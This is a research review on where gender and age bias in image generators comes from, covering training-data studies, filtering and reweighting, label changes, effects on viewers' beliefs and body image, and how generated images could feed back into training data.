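These measures mainly change who appears in a picture, but the text they add can also introduce conventions of its own. OpenAI's rewritten prompts gave the female doctor an expression of "gentle concern and genuine compassion", and the male doctor a gentle smile and "a glint of determination in his eyes". Two prompts are too few to establish a pattern, but a researcher could collect thousands of rewritten prompts and count such phrases. The system also put the man in his forties but gave the woman no age, so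 her apparent age depended on the image model. Researchers could easily test whether rewriting can also produce older women by adding a random adult age to every prompt that doesn't specify one.

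## How much of this behaviour comes from the training data?

An image generator that produces young women for a neutral prompt may do so because of its training pictures or text, or because of words that a company adds to the prompt. Researchers need to know what the training data contained to separate these causes, so most of the evidence comes from models with public data, such as the first versions of Stable Diffusion. Some studies check whether a skew in the data predicts the same skew in the model's outputs, and others change the data and retrain the model.

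### How well the data predicts the model

Girrbach and colleagues used their gender labels for LAION-400M to compare the data with the models. They took 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" and "client", that each appeared in at least 100 captions. For each category, they kept the matching pictures that showed only women or only men and calculated the share that showed women.

They then measured how strongly CLIP models trained on LAION-400M associate each category with women or men. They compared the embedding of the category's name with the embeddings of many pictures of each gender:

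$$\text{lean} = \frac{\text{average similarity to women's pictures} - \text{average similarity to men's pictures}}{\text{standard deviation of all the similarities}}.$$

They prompted Stable Diffusion with phrases such as "A picture of a sailor". For each category, they aimed for 100 pictures that each showed one person of clear gender, and counted the women.

Finally, they fitted a straight line that predicts a model's lean from the data, and reported how well it fits as

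$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_c (y_c - \hat{y}_c)^2}{\sum_c (y_c - \bar{y})^2}.$$

Here $y_c$ is the model's lean for category $c$, $\hat{y}_c$ is the line's prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average over all categories. $R^2$ is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than guessing the average every time.

For CLIP, $R^2$ was 0.71 when the pictures of women and men came from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 with two other collections. It was 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 0.63 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. These are strong relationships, but predictions based on them can still be far off. If the share of women in generated pictures typically differed from its average by 30 percentage points, the fitted line's predictions would typically be off by about 18 points, because $\sqrt{1 - 0.64} = 0.6$.

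Girrbach and colleagues summarise this by saying that the data predicts 60 to 70% of the models' gender bias. That percentage is an $R^2$, which measures how closely the categories follow a line, not how strong the model's skew is. A generator that showed exactly half the data's share of women in every category would still have an $R^2$ of 1.

Some or all of the other 30 to 40% may also come from the data. Girrbach and colleagues point out that words can affect each other indirectly. If "pilot" often appears with "cockpit", and "cockpit" with men, a model may associate pilots with men more strongly than the pictures of pilots alone would predict. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised $R^2$ by only one to three points. Some of the mismatch probably comes from how the data was measured, since a caption containing "baker" may refer to someone called Baker. Stable Diffusion's developers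 trained it on parts of LAION-5B, so LAION-400M is only a stand-in for its training data. With 100 pictures per category, chance would account for only about 3% of the variation in the example above.

Some of the behaviour that can be predicted from Girrbach and colleagues' counts of LAION images may not come from those images. Stable Diffusion 1.4 processes prompts with CLIP's text encoder, which OpenAI trained on a different collection. If "nurse" is associated with women in both collections, the LAION counts will predict the generator's output whichever collection the association came from.

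The study measured gender but not age or beauty. A generator could match the share of women in every occupation and still make all of them look twenty years too young. Repeating the analysis for age would require age labels for LAION-400M. Girrbach and colleagues' results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired the categories with people who were not White.

The choice of data also seems to matter more than a model's design. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) compared 131 CLIP models, which covered 55 designs and 26 training datasets. The study measured whether embeddings for one group lay closer to pleasant words and pictures than embeddings for another. The pairs of groups included women and men, and young and old people. The dataset was the strongest predictor of the results,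 and the design made little difference. Models trained on heavily filtered datasets tended to have stronger associations, especially if a neural network did the filtering.

That fits the evidence that quality filters can favour some groups, but the analysis seems to combine social biases with harmless associations, such as flowers being more pleasant than insects. It also tested gender and age separately, so it can't show whether age makes a bigger difference for women than for men.

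### Changing which pictures the model sees

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how filtering training data unintentionally changed the gender balance of a model's images. OpenAI had built classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from DALL-E 2's training data. It set them to remove too much rather than too little, and they discarded about 5% of the data. To check the effect, staff trained two copies of another image generator, GLIDE, with identical settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. When prompted for "a ceo", the first produced more men than women, and the second produced almost only men.

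The filters reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggested that the original data showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also have been biased.

Those percentages look too small to explain the result for chief executives. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have gone from 50% of their combined uses to $0.86/(0.86+0.94)$, or 47.8%. Perhaps the filters removed a much larger share of the pictures of businesswomen, or perhaps GLIDE amplified a small change. OpenAI gave no counts for that prompt, so the impression may also be based on few pictures.

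OpenAI then gave extra weight to the kinds of pictures that the filters had tended to remove. Another classifier estimated the probability $p$ that a picture came from the unfiltered data rather than the filtered data. In training, the program multiplied the penalty for errors on that picture by

$$\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A picture with $p = 0.8$ therefore counted four times. After further training with these weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one. With the weights applied, the frequencies of the words "woman" and "man" were within about 1% of their original values.

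The skew toward men grew when the data changed and shrank when OpenAI corrected for the change, as we would expect if the data caused it. But the correction only restored the original imbalance, in which most chief executives were men. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, the company loosened its filters for sexual images for the next version, and this reduced the bias against generating women.

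The filtering may have affected age in the opposite direction. If the sexual pictures mostly showed young women, removing them would have left fewer women but raised their average age. OpenAI's post doesn't cover age, so this is a guess, but it shows why a finding about the number of women can't be treated as a finding about their ages.

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues ran a larger and more deliberate test in *CLIP the Bias* (2024). They trained more than 150 CLIP-type models on captioned web pictures, some on the original data and some on a balanced selection. For the balanced selection, an algorithm kept about 90% of the examples, chosen so that women and men were equally common and gender was, as far as possible, unrelated to occupation.

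For their largest models, the researchers showed the model one picture of a woman and one of a man and had it choose which person was, for example, a nurse. The score is the difference between how often it chose each gender, for the occupation with the largest difference:

| Source of the test pictures | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
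| MIAP (whole scenes, not only faces) | 28.4 | 20.5 |

A score of 38.8 means the model chose one gender about 69% of the time and the other about 31%. Balancing changed the split to about 65% and 35%. Across the three collections, balancing removed between an eighth and a little over a quarter of the bias.

This doesn't mean that three-quarters of the bias came from outside the data, because the balancing was imperfect. It relied on software to infer people's gender and occupation. For these models, the algorithm was also designed to separate gender from related objects, such as computers and briefcases. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found in their smaller models that this extra requirement made the link between gender and occupation harder to remove, so simpler balancing might have worked better.

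Balancing also did not change how the pictures show women and men. If women and nurses in the data are both younger and smile more than average, a model can connect women with nursing through youth and smiles, even when the data has as many male nurses as female ones. Media styling conventions could survive this way in a perfectly balanced dataset. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

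Their smaller models also showed that some biases are easier to correct than others. They divided training into two stages, one with balanced data and one without. The models' general tendency to favour "man" over "woman" for unrelated pictures depended heavily on which data came last, even if that stage made up only a tenth of the training. The link between gender and occupation changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that stage came first or last.

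These results suggest that fine-tuning a finished model on balanced pictures could correct the number of women fairly quickly but would take longer to break the link between women and youth, an association like the one between gender and occupation. However, the researchers studied only CLIP-type models, and image generators may respond differently.

### Changing the labels

Kolling, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Facial Analysis Systems by Incorporating Label Diversity*, tested a different stage by replacing CelebA's "Attractive" label on a fixed set of pictures. They kept about 137,000 mostly frontal training pictures and relabelled them using three geometric rules. One compared facial proportions with the golden ratio (about 1.618), one measured symmetry, and one used the proportions that Renaissance artists recommended. They trained a separate classifier on each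 set of labels and tested every classifier against CelebA's original labels.

Their measure of bias was the difference between women and men in how often the classifier missed a face that CelebA labels attractive:

| Labels used in training | Women's share of faces labelled attractive | Agreement with CelebA's labels | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA's labellers | 77% | 81% | 0.29 |
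| Golden ratio | 66–68% | 55–56% | 0.14–0.16 |
| Symmetry | 58% | 51% | 0.08–0.09 |
| Renaissance proportions | 44–50% | 43–44% | 0.13–0.17 |

The ranges cover five thresholds for counting a face as attractive. The pictures were the same throughout, so the changes must come from the labels. But the smaller gaps are a weak argument for geometry. A classifier that answered at random would have no gap, and the classifiers with the smaller gaps agreed with CelebA's labellers about as often as random answers would.

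A weighted mixture of all four types of classifier gave a more useful result. Its labels differed from CelebA's on 20% of the pictures, about the same as for the classifier trained only on CelebA's labels, and its gap was 0.17.

The starting figure of 0.29 may be wrong, though. The same results table gives a gap of 0.176 between women and men in how often the classifier correctly finds attractive faces. Every attractive face is either found or missed, so the two gaps should be equal. If 0.176 is the right value, the mixture with 20% errors hardly reduced the bias. But two earlier correction methods in Kolling and colleagues' comparison still had gaps of 0.20 and 0.23, which makes 0.29 more plausible as an uncorrected figure.

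These are also gaps between women and men of all ages combined. The experiment shows that labels influence a classifier's gender gap, but it doesn't test whether the labels reflect a double standard of ageing.

### A generator trained only on celebrity photographs

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained image generators from scratch on about 160,000 celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset, without captions or labels. These generators take no prompt and produce faces like those in their training data. Any convention in their output must therefore have come from the photographs or the training process.

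The researchers generated 10,000 faces and used a classifier to estimate what share had each of CelebA's features. They compared these rates with the same classifier's estimates for real CelebA photographs that the generator had never seen. For fairly clear-cut features, including "Male" and "Gray Hair", the two rates differed by an average of 0.71 percentage points at best. For features that vary by degree, including "Young", "Attractive" and "Heavy Makeup", the average difference was at least 3.25 points.

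The larger difference for "Young" and "Attractive" doesn't necessarily mean that the generator changed those features more. A classifier gives each face a score and answers "yes" above a threshold $t$. If the scores of generated faces are all higher by a small amount $\delta$, the share of positive answers rises by

$$\int_{t-\delta}^{t} f(x)\,dx,$$

where $f$ describes how the scores of real faces are spread. This is the share of faces just below the threshold. Many faces are borderline cases of "attractive", but few are borderline cases of "male", so the same small change in scores affects the first label much more.

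A generator trained on celebrity photographs reproduces their mix of features fairly closely, including youth and make-up. This is probably the clearest evidence that conventions in pictures can pass into a generator without text. The match was less close for a smaller version of the same generator and for BigGAN, an older type.

Zhang and colleagues measured each feature separately. Their main results don't report how often "Young" and "Male" occur together, so a generator could match both rates in the training data and still change the age gap between women and men. They also didn't train a comparison model on photographs of ordinary people, so their results don't show how much of the output depends on the pictures being of celebrities.

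### Do models exaggerate the data?

If a generator's pictures are more skewed than its training data, copying alone can't explain the skew. Researchers call this bias amplification, and they disagree about how much of it happens. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, examined Stable Diffusion with 62 occupations and four short prompts. If $T$ is the percentage of women in the training pictures for an occupation and $G$ the percentage in the generated ones, the amplification is

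$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|.$$

For example, if women are 25% of the engineers in the training data and 10% in the output, $A$ is $40 - 25 = 15$ percentage points. Across occupations that skewed toward the same gender in both sets, version 1.4 seemed to amplify the skew by an average of 12.57 points.

Much of this came from a mismatch between captions and prompts. Caption writers tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, captions indicated gender for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics and 30% of those of male mechanics. The prompt "a photo of the face of a mechanic" is most like the captions that don't mention gender, which mostly accompany pictures of men. A generator that copied these pictures faithfully would draw a smaller share of women than the full set of mechanic pictures contains.

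Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with training captions that were more like their prompts:

| Training captions used for comparison | Amplification in version 1.4 | Amplification in version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any that mention the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Only those without gender words | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Those most similar to the prompts | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Those most similar, without gender words | 4.35 | 3.59 |

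Using the training captions themselves as prompts left hardly any amplification. The remaining 4.35 points in the table also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 1.11 for "A photo of the face of" to 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". This suggests that the matching was still imperfect for some prompts, rather than that the model exaggerates everything by a fixed amount.

Seshadri and colleagues' comparison is the right one for tracing where a skew comes from, and it indicates that Stable Diffusion learned most of its gender skew from the training data. This finding makes no difference to users, who type short prompts and see a smaller share of female mechanics than the training data contains.

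The same mechanism could make generated women look younger, although this study did not examine age. Suppose 100 training pictures show 60 younger women and 40 older ones, and captions mention age for 5 of the younger women and 25 of the older. The captions that say only "woman" then accompany 55 younger women and 15 older ones. Given the prompt "woman", a generator that reproduced those proportions would draw a younger woman 79% of the time, although younger women make up only 60% of the pictures. Counting how often captions mention age for younger and older women and men would show whether this happens.

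The settings used to generate images can also strengthen or weaken a trained model's bias. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, found both effects when they kept trained diffusion models fixed and changed only how the models turned noise into pictures. Their data included BFFHQ, a set of faces in which age and gender are correlated.

One of these settings is guidance, which makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. It uses the same formula as a negative prompt, but with an empty prompt in place of the list of things to avoid. Roos and colleagues expected strong guidance to increase bias because it moves pictures towards typical examples of whatever the prompt names.

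The guidance strength a user or company chooses can exaggerate an age gap that exists in the training data. Suppose 70% of the pictures captioned "woman" show someone under 40, compared with 50% of all pictures of people. At a guidance strength of 2, an idealised generator multiplies each group's share of the "woman" pictures by the ratio of that share to the group's share of all pictures of people. The younger group gets $0.7 \times 0.7/0.5 = 0.98$ and the older group $0.3 \times 0.3/0.5 = 0.18$. When these are rescaled to add up to 100%, the younger group's share rises from 70% to 84%. Real generators don't follow this rule exactly.

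### The same association in text

Text is another possible source. Guilbeault and colleagues tested GPT-2 Large, an early language model that OpenAI trained only on text. They used the model's embeddings to place 3,495 social categories on two scales, one from female to male and the other from young to old. Positions on the two scales had a correlation of 0.87. "Intern" was among the categories near the young and female end, and "chairman of the board" was among those near the old and male end. They found similar patterns in eight other language models.

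The correlation is remarkably high, given that an occupation's share of women is almost unrelated to its workers' median age in American labour statistics. But because it compares categories, it shows only that words associated with women also tend to be associated with youth, not that a female lawyer is described as younger than a male one.

In a more direct test in June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using 16 women's names and 16 men's names that were similar in popularity and apparent age. For the same occupations, applicants with women's names were on average 1.6 years younger than those with men's names, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 years less experience.

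The same model then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants tended to get higher scores, and each extra year of age raised men's scores by about 0.04 points more than women's, which adds up to less than one point over 20 years. The direction matches the convention that maturity adds to men's authority, but the effect is tiny, and young women scored higher than young men.

GPT-4o mini is now an old model, and 1.6 years is a much smaller gap than the three to six and a half years in the celebrity collections with known ages. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the celebrity collections don't hold occupation constant. Still, GPT-2 and the résumés both contain the association between women and youth, and neither involves pictures.

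This matters for image generators because they also depend on text. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) notes that biases can reach a generator's pictures through its text encoder and its training data. Dinkar and colleagues found that using a language model to expand the prompt made no significant difference to the apparent age of the people pictured. However, this tested only the effect of the extra description, because a text encoder also processed the short prompts.

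Film and advertising could still be a source of the association between women and youth found in text. The web is full of celebrity gossip, film reviews and beauty advice, and language models may have learned media conventions from this writing. Guilbeault and colleagues argue that the entertainment industry's practices can't account for how strongly text from so many sources links women with youth, but they did not measure how much of that text is about entertainers.

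### An experiment that would isolate media imagery

To find out how much of the effect comes from media pictures, researchers could train the same generator separately on two sets of pictures that differ only in their source. One set would contain film stills, celebrity portraits and advertisements. The other would contain photographs of ordinary people, some of which could come from FairFace's training collection. Each caption would be only the word "woman" or "man", so that the generator could not learn the convention from the captions.

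Two pools would not be enough, because media pictures differ from ordinary ones in both the choice of people and their styling. Adding versions in which women and men have the same spread of ages would separate these influences:

| Source of the pictures | Ages left as they are | Ages matched between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Media | Casting and styling can both have an effect | Only styling can have an effect |
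| Ordinary photographs | Comparison for the pool above | Comparison for the pool above |

Let $d$ again be the gap between the shares of women and men who look under 40 in a pool, and $m$ the same gap in the generator's output. The bias transfer between the two pools with unmatched ages is then

$$b = \frac{m_{\text{media}} - m_{\text{ordinary}}}{d_{\text{media}} - d_{\text{ordinary}}}.$$

A value near 1 would mean that the generator passes on the difference in the data unchanged, a value above 1 that it exaggerates the difference, and a value near 0 that its age gap comes from somewhere else. The matched pools would show whether women in the media-trained generator's images still wear more make-up or get higher attractiveness ratings when casting can't be the reason.

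People rather than software should judge the ages, without knowing which pool each generator was trained on. Each generator would also need several training runs, since results vary somewhat between runs. The computing needed would be manageable, because Zhang and colleagues trained their largest generator on eight graphics processors.

Their study comes closest to this design, but it includes only the media pool with its ages unchanged. OpenAI and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues changed the balance of women and men in the data, and Kolling and colleagues changed the labels, but none of them varied whether the pictures came from the media. In 2025, Guilbeault and colleagues still left for future work the question of whether the entertainment industry's aesthetic norms and hiring biases affect how age and gender are associated elsewhere.

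Even this experiment would probably underestimate the media's influence. Ordinary people copy poses from advertisements and apply beauty filters before they post a photograph, so any large collection of recent pictures is likely to contain media conventions.

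## Do these images change what viewers believe, and do they return as training data?

Search engines and image generators show many people pictures in which the women are young. Viewers may draw conclusions from these pictures about the actual ages of women in a profession, or about how they themselves should look. Developers may also train new models on generated pictures. Psychologists have run experiments on viewers, but the evidence on training is mostly indirect.

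### Age estimates after an image search

In November 2023, Guilbeault and colleagues ran an experiment with American adults chosen to match the population by sex, age and ethnicity. They preregistered their hypotheses and methods. Of the 500 people they recruited, 459 finished. Each person considered 22 occupations drawn at random from a list of 54 that included astronaut, chief executive, dressmaker and fashion model.

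One group searched Google Images for each occupation, chose a picture and uploaded it. They recorded whether it showed a woman or a man and then estimated the average age of people in that occupation. The control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, before estimating the same ages.

Estimates were 5.46 years lower after people had uploaded a woman's picture than after they had uploaded a man's. Everyone in that comparison had just looked at pictures of the occupation, so it doesn't show what they would have estimated without seeing them. Compared with the control group's estimates, the image group's were 1.75 years lower after uploading a woman's picture and 0.64 years higher after uploading a man's.

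These two differences add up to 2.39 years, less than half of 5.46, and the article's main text doesn't explain the mismatch. The larger figure may still include differences between occupations. If people uploaded women mostly for fashion models and men mostly for chief executives, the estimates would differ even if the pictures had influenced nobody. The article reports holding occupation constant, which should have prevented this. But its regression, which adjusts for occupation and for the person making the estimate, also suggests a smaller figure. In the control group, people who associated an occupation with women put its average age 2.15 years lower than people who associated it with men. In the image group, this gap was 0.84 years wider, for a total of about three years.

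The pictures seem to have added 0.84 years to what people already believed. The effect is modest but statistically reliable.

### What the choice of picture leaves open

Participants were randomly assigned to search for occupations or not, but each person chose their own picture. Someone who already thinks of nurses as young women may scroll past male or older nurses, in which case the belief would explain the choice of picture, rather than the picture causing the belief.

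The published figures allow a partial check, which is this reference's own calculation. Suppose the pictures changed nobody's mind and only sorted people by what they already thought. The image group's estimates would then match the control group's on average, with the low ones cancelling out the high ones. If $w$ is the share of uploads that showed women, this requires

$$-1.75\,w + 0.64\,(1 - w) = 0, \qquad w = \frac{0.64}{2.39} \approx 0.27.$$

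Sorting alone can therefore explain the result only if about 27% of the uploads showed women. If half of them did, sorting alone would put the image group's average 0.56 years below the control group's, so the pictures must have had some influence. Guilbeault and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can count how many uploads showed women.

It would still be unclear whether people had responded to the gender or the apparent age of the person pictured. Women in Google's results look younger than men, so a participant who had just uploaded a picture of a woman of 30 may have used her age as a guide to the occupation. Assigning pictures at random, with gender and apparent age varied separately, would show which of the two matters. Participants also gave their estimates straight after the uploads, and nobody asked them again a week later.

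According to the article's abstract, searching for images amplified bias in hiring preferences as well as beliefs. The main evidence for the hiring claim is that control participants gave a higher ideal age for new recruits in occupations they associated with men, with a correlation of 0.58. Because these participants had looked at pictures of apples and guitars rather than occupations, the correlation can't show that pictures caused this preference.

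### Ovens, hair dryers and lipstick

In *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested a different kind of search result: errors, such as a photo app wrongly finding an oven in a picture of a woman. They did not detect the change in beliefs that they had predicted.

They first asked 80 people which of 80 everyday objects are stereotypically linked to women or men. Only 13 objects seemed stereotyped to more than half of them, including handbags and wine glasses for women and ties for men. Nobody saw a stereotype in 18 others, including keyboards, which machine-learning researchers had treated as stereotypically male.

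In the main experiment, 600 people imagined that a page of search results was their own phone album and looked for a particular picture. Some saw pictures of women that the program had wrongly tagged with a stereotypical object, such as an oven. Others saw pictures of men with the same error, or pictures of women wrongly tagged with a neutral object, such as a bowl. Afterwards the researchers asked who uses ovens more, who tends to be the homemaker, and how warm and competent women are. They also measured sexist attitudes and feelings towards women.

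Participants then did some of the work that produces training data. They chose the three most relevant tags for a picture of a person, who looked like either a woman or a man, with both an oven and a bowl. They also wrote a caption for a picture of a woman and a man with one of the two objects. If stereotyped results had influenced these answers, one model's errors could have entered the labels used to train the next. After correcting for the number of tests, Wang and colleagues found none of the differences they had predicted in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. They analysed the captions only descriptively.

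The errors did bother people. In a separate study, 100 participants rated from 0 to 9 how personally harmful they found various errors. Women rated the stereotypical errors 1.06 points higher than the neutral ones (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.47). For men the difference was 0.18, which is compatible with zero. A larger study asked 300 people how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed the errors made them. Women rated the stereotypical errors 0.67 points higher than the neutral ones, and men rated them 0.33 higher.

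The pattern was different for clothing and cosmetics. Men in particular objected more when a program wrongly detected something like lipstick on a man than on a woman. A developer trying to minimise complaints would make the program less likely to detect make-up on men, which would strengthen the convention that make-up belongs to women. For this reason, Wang and colleagues warn against taking such reactions at face value.

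### Why the two experiments can both be right

Most people have no firm idea how old the average marine engineer is, so a single picture can easily shift their guess by a year or two. A picture is less likely to change their views about women and kitchens, which they have had a lifetime to form. Wang and colleagues note that an earlier experiment did find an effect on beliefs when it used obscure occupations, such as peruker (wig-maker), about which hardly anyone has a stereotype.

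The tasks also differed. Guilbeault and colleagues had people look for a typical picture of an occupation and then asked them about that occupation, 22 times in a row. In the other experiment, the program made visible mistakes, and people may reasonably learn nothing about women from those.

If the 600 participants were split evenly into three groups of 200, a comparison of two groups had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations, and a lower chance once the researchers corrected for many tests. The study would often miss smaller effects. The search experiment had about 10,000 age estimates, so it could detect much smaller differences, although estimates from the same person are not independent.

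Earlier studies of search results suggest that the effects are small. Wang and colleagues cite two of them. In one, the pictures accounted for 7% of a person's opinion about how many women or men work in an occupation. In the other, estimates of a gender's share of an occupation rose by roughly 5% as its share of the pictures went from 10% to 50% and then to 90%. Wang and colleagues call their own experiment a conservative test because the harm may build up over years from many sources. That is plausible, but a short experiment can't confirm it.

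### Generated bodies and women's view of their own

Neither experiment was about beauty, and both used search results rather than pictures generated from a default prompt. The studies that do use images of generated people mostly measure how women feel about their own bodies after seeing the images.

*Filtering Trust: Disclosing the Role of Artificial Intelligence Decreases Trust in Technology* (2026) is the most relevant to policy, because it tested whether telling viewers that AI made the pictures helps. It showed 296 women who regularly use social media ten AI-generated Instagram pictures of female content creators. One group knew that AI had made the pictures and the other did not. Satisfaction with their own bodies fell in both groups on both measures (p < 0.001), with no significant difference between the groups. Trust in technology fell more among the women who knew.

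With 296 people, an average fall of only about a fifth of a standard deviation of the individual changes can give a p-value below 0.001, so the p-value doesn't show that the fall was large. Both groups saw pictures of generated women, so the study can't separate the effect of the pictures from the effect of answering questions about one's body twice, and it is better evidence about the labels than about the pictures.

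Kaplan (2025), in *Examining How Viewing AI-Images Affects Body Dissatisfaction in Female College Students*, included the missing comparison. The 125 students saw celebrities, AI-generated celebrities, travel pictures or AI-generated travel pictures. The groups did not differ significantly, but each had only about 31 people. A difference between two groups of that size would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected. Few psychologists would expect an effect that large from ten minutes of looking at pictures.

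Comparing generated influencers with real ones is more useful still, because women already see many real ones. *Psychology experiment compares how real and computer-generated influencers affect women across adulthood* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that showed more than 300 adult women matched Instagram photographs of human and AI-generated influencers. The generated ones may harm body image to a similar degree. If so, image generators add more pictures of a familiar kind, and the harm depends on how many more of them women see.

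Some generated pictures show the viewer herself. In *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self*, Soman, Mishra and Chakladar (2026) reviewed research on beauty filters, avatars and similar technology. Eight studies qualified from 624 search records, which included duplicates. Those studies link distress to the gap between a person's actual and improved appearance, but none measured whether people appreciated their bodies, so the review provides little evidence about who is unharmed.

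*Impact of artificial intelligence-generated self-images on children's body image development* reports a survey of 302 children in Mexico, in which those with more exposure to generative AI were less satisfied with their bodies. Satisfaction scores averaged 3.0 in the low-exposure group, 2.7 in the middle group and 2.1 in the high-exposure group. The paper reports that exposure accounts for 9% of the variation in scores ($\eta^2 = 0.09$), but the averages and standard deviations in its table imply about 17%. Rounding can't explain the difference, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The association may also run the other way, because children who dislike their looks may be keener on software that changes them.

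None of these studies compared the woman a generator produces by default with a plainer or older one. That comparison would isolate the effect of the beauty convention, and a generator could easily supply the pictures. Body image is also only half of Sontag's subject. A woman's satisfaction with her own body does not indicate whether she, or a man shown the same pictures, now thinks less of older women's looks.

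### How a loop would work

Generated pictures can affect later models only if people publish them, developers collect them, and they get through filters. Axios' *The body image battle is real in 2026* (2026) reports that TikTok encourages creators to label pictures and videos made or heavily edited with AI, but that likely AI-generated content still appears unlabeled. Missing labels make it harder for developers to exclude such pictures.

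It is tempting to assume that any convention must grow stronger each time round. A simple model shows that this depends on two quantities. Let $d$ again be the gap between the shares of women and men who look under 40, written $d_0$ for ordinary photographs and $d_t$ for the pool used in training round $t$. Suppose that the gap in the generated pictures people publish is $b$ times the gap in the pool, and that a share $s$ of the next pool consists of such pictures. Then

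$$d_{t+1} = (1-s)\,d_0 + s\,b\,d_t.$$

As long as $sb$ is below 1, the gap settles at

$$d^{*} = \frac{(1-s)\,d_0}{1 - sb}.$$

If the gap in photographs is 10 percentage points, it settles at these values:

| Share of the pool that is generated | $b = 0.8$ | $b = 1$ | $b = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.5 points | 10 points | 10.5 points |
| 50% | 8.3 points | 10 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 5.6 points | 10 points | 50 points |

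If a generator copies its training data exactly, the gap stays the same no matter how many of its images are added to the pool. If it exaggerates the gap slightly, the effect is small while most of the pool is photographs but large once most of it is generated. This model is crude because it leaves out what a generator learns from text and assumes that photographers don't change their habits.

The value of $b$ depends on users as well as on the generator. Seshadri and colleagues got more skewed pictures from short prompts than from training captions. Users also choose which pictures to publish. If a generator offers four portraits and the user posts the best-looking one, the published pictures can be more beautiful than the training data, even if the generator matches that data accurately. A company can counter such skews by rewriting prompts, as OpenAI did.

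Nobody seems to have tracked the age gap between women and men in generated pictures through several rounds of training. To do so, researchers would train a generator, mix its pictures with the original photographs, train a new generator on the mixture and repeat, with people judging the ages at each round. Running the experiment once with randomly chosen pictures and once with pictures that users had picked would show how much of any growth in the gap comes from users' choices.

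### Signs of a loop in practice

Parts of the loop already exist outside the laboratory. Stability AI deliberately included synthetic data when it trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The first Stable Diffusion was an earlier, indirect case. The LAION aesthetic predictor, which helped to choose its training images, had learned partly from ratings of computer-generated pictures, so it passed on people's taste in those pictures rather than the pictures themselves.

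No study has shown the complete loop, in which generated images return as training data and make a later model's women younger or more beautiful. Comparing successive generators can't settle whether this happens. Doh and colleagues found more "attractive" default women in Stable Diffusion 3.5 than in 2.1, which a loop could explain, but so could changes to the design, the filters or the captions.

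Researchers could instead look for the effect in the data by collecting captioned pictures from the web for each year, separating generated images from photographs as well as they can, and comparing the apparent ages of women and men in each group. LAION-5B would be a good starting point because Stable Diffusion was trained on it, so the model can't have caused the link between women and youth in that dataset.
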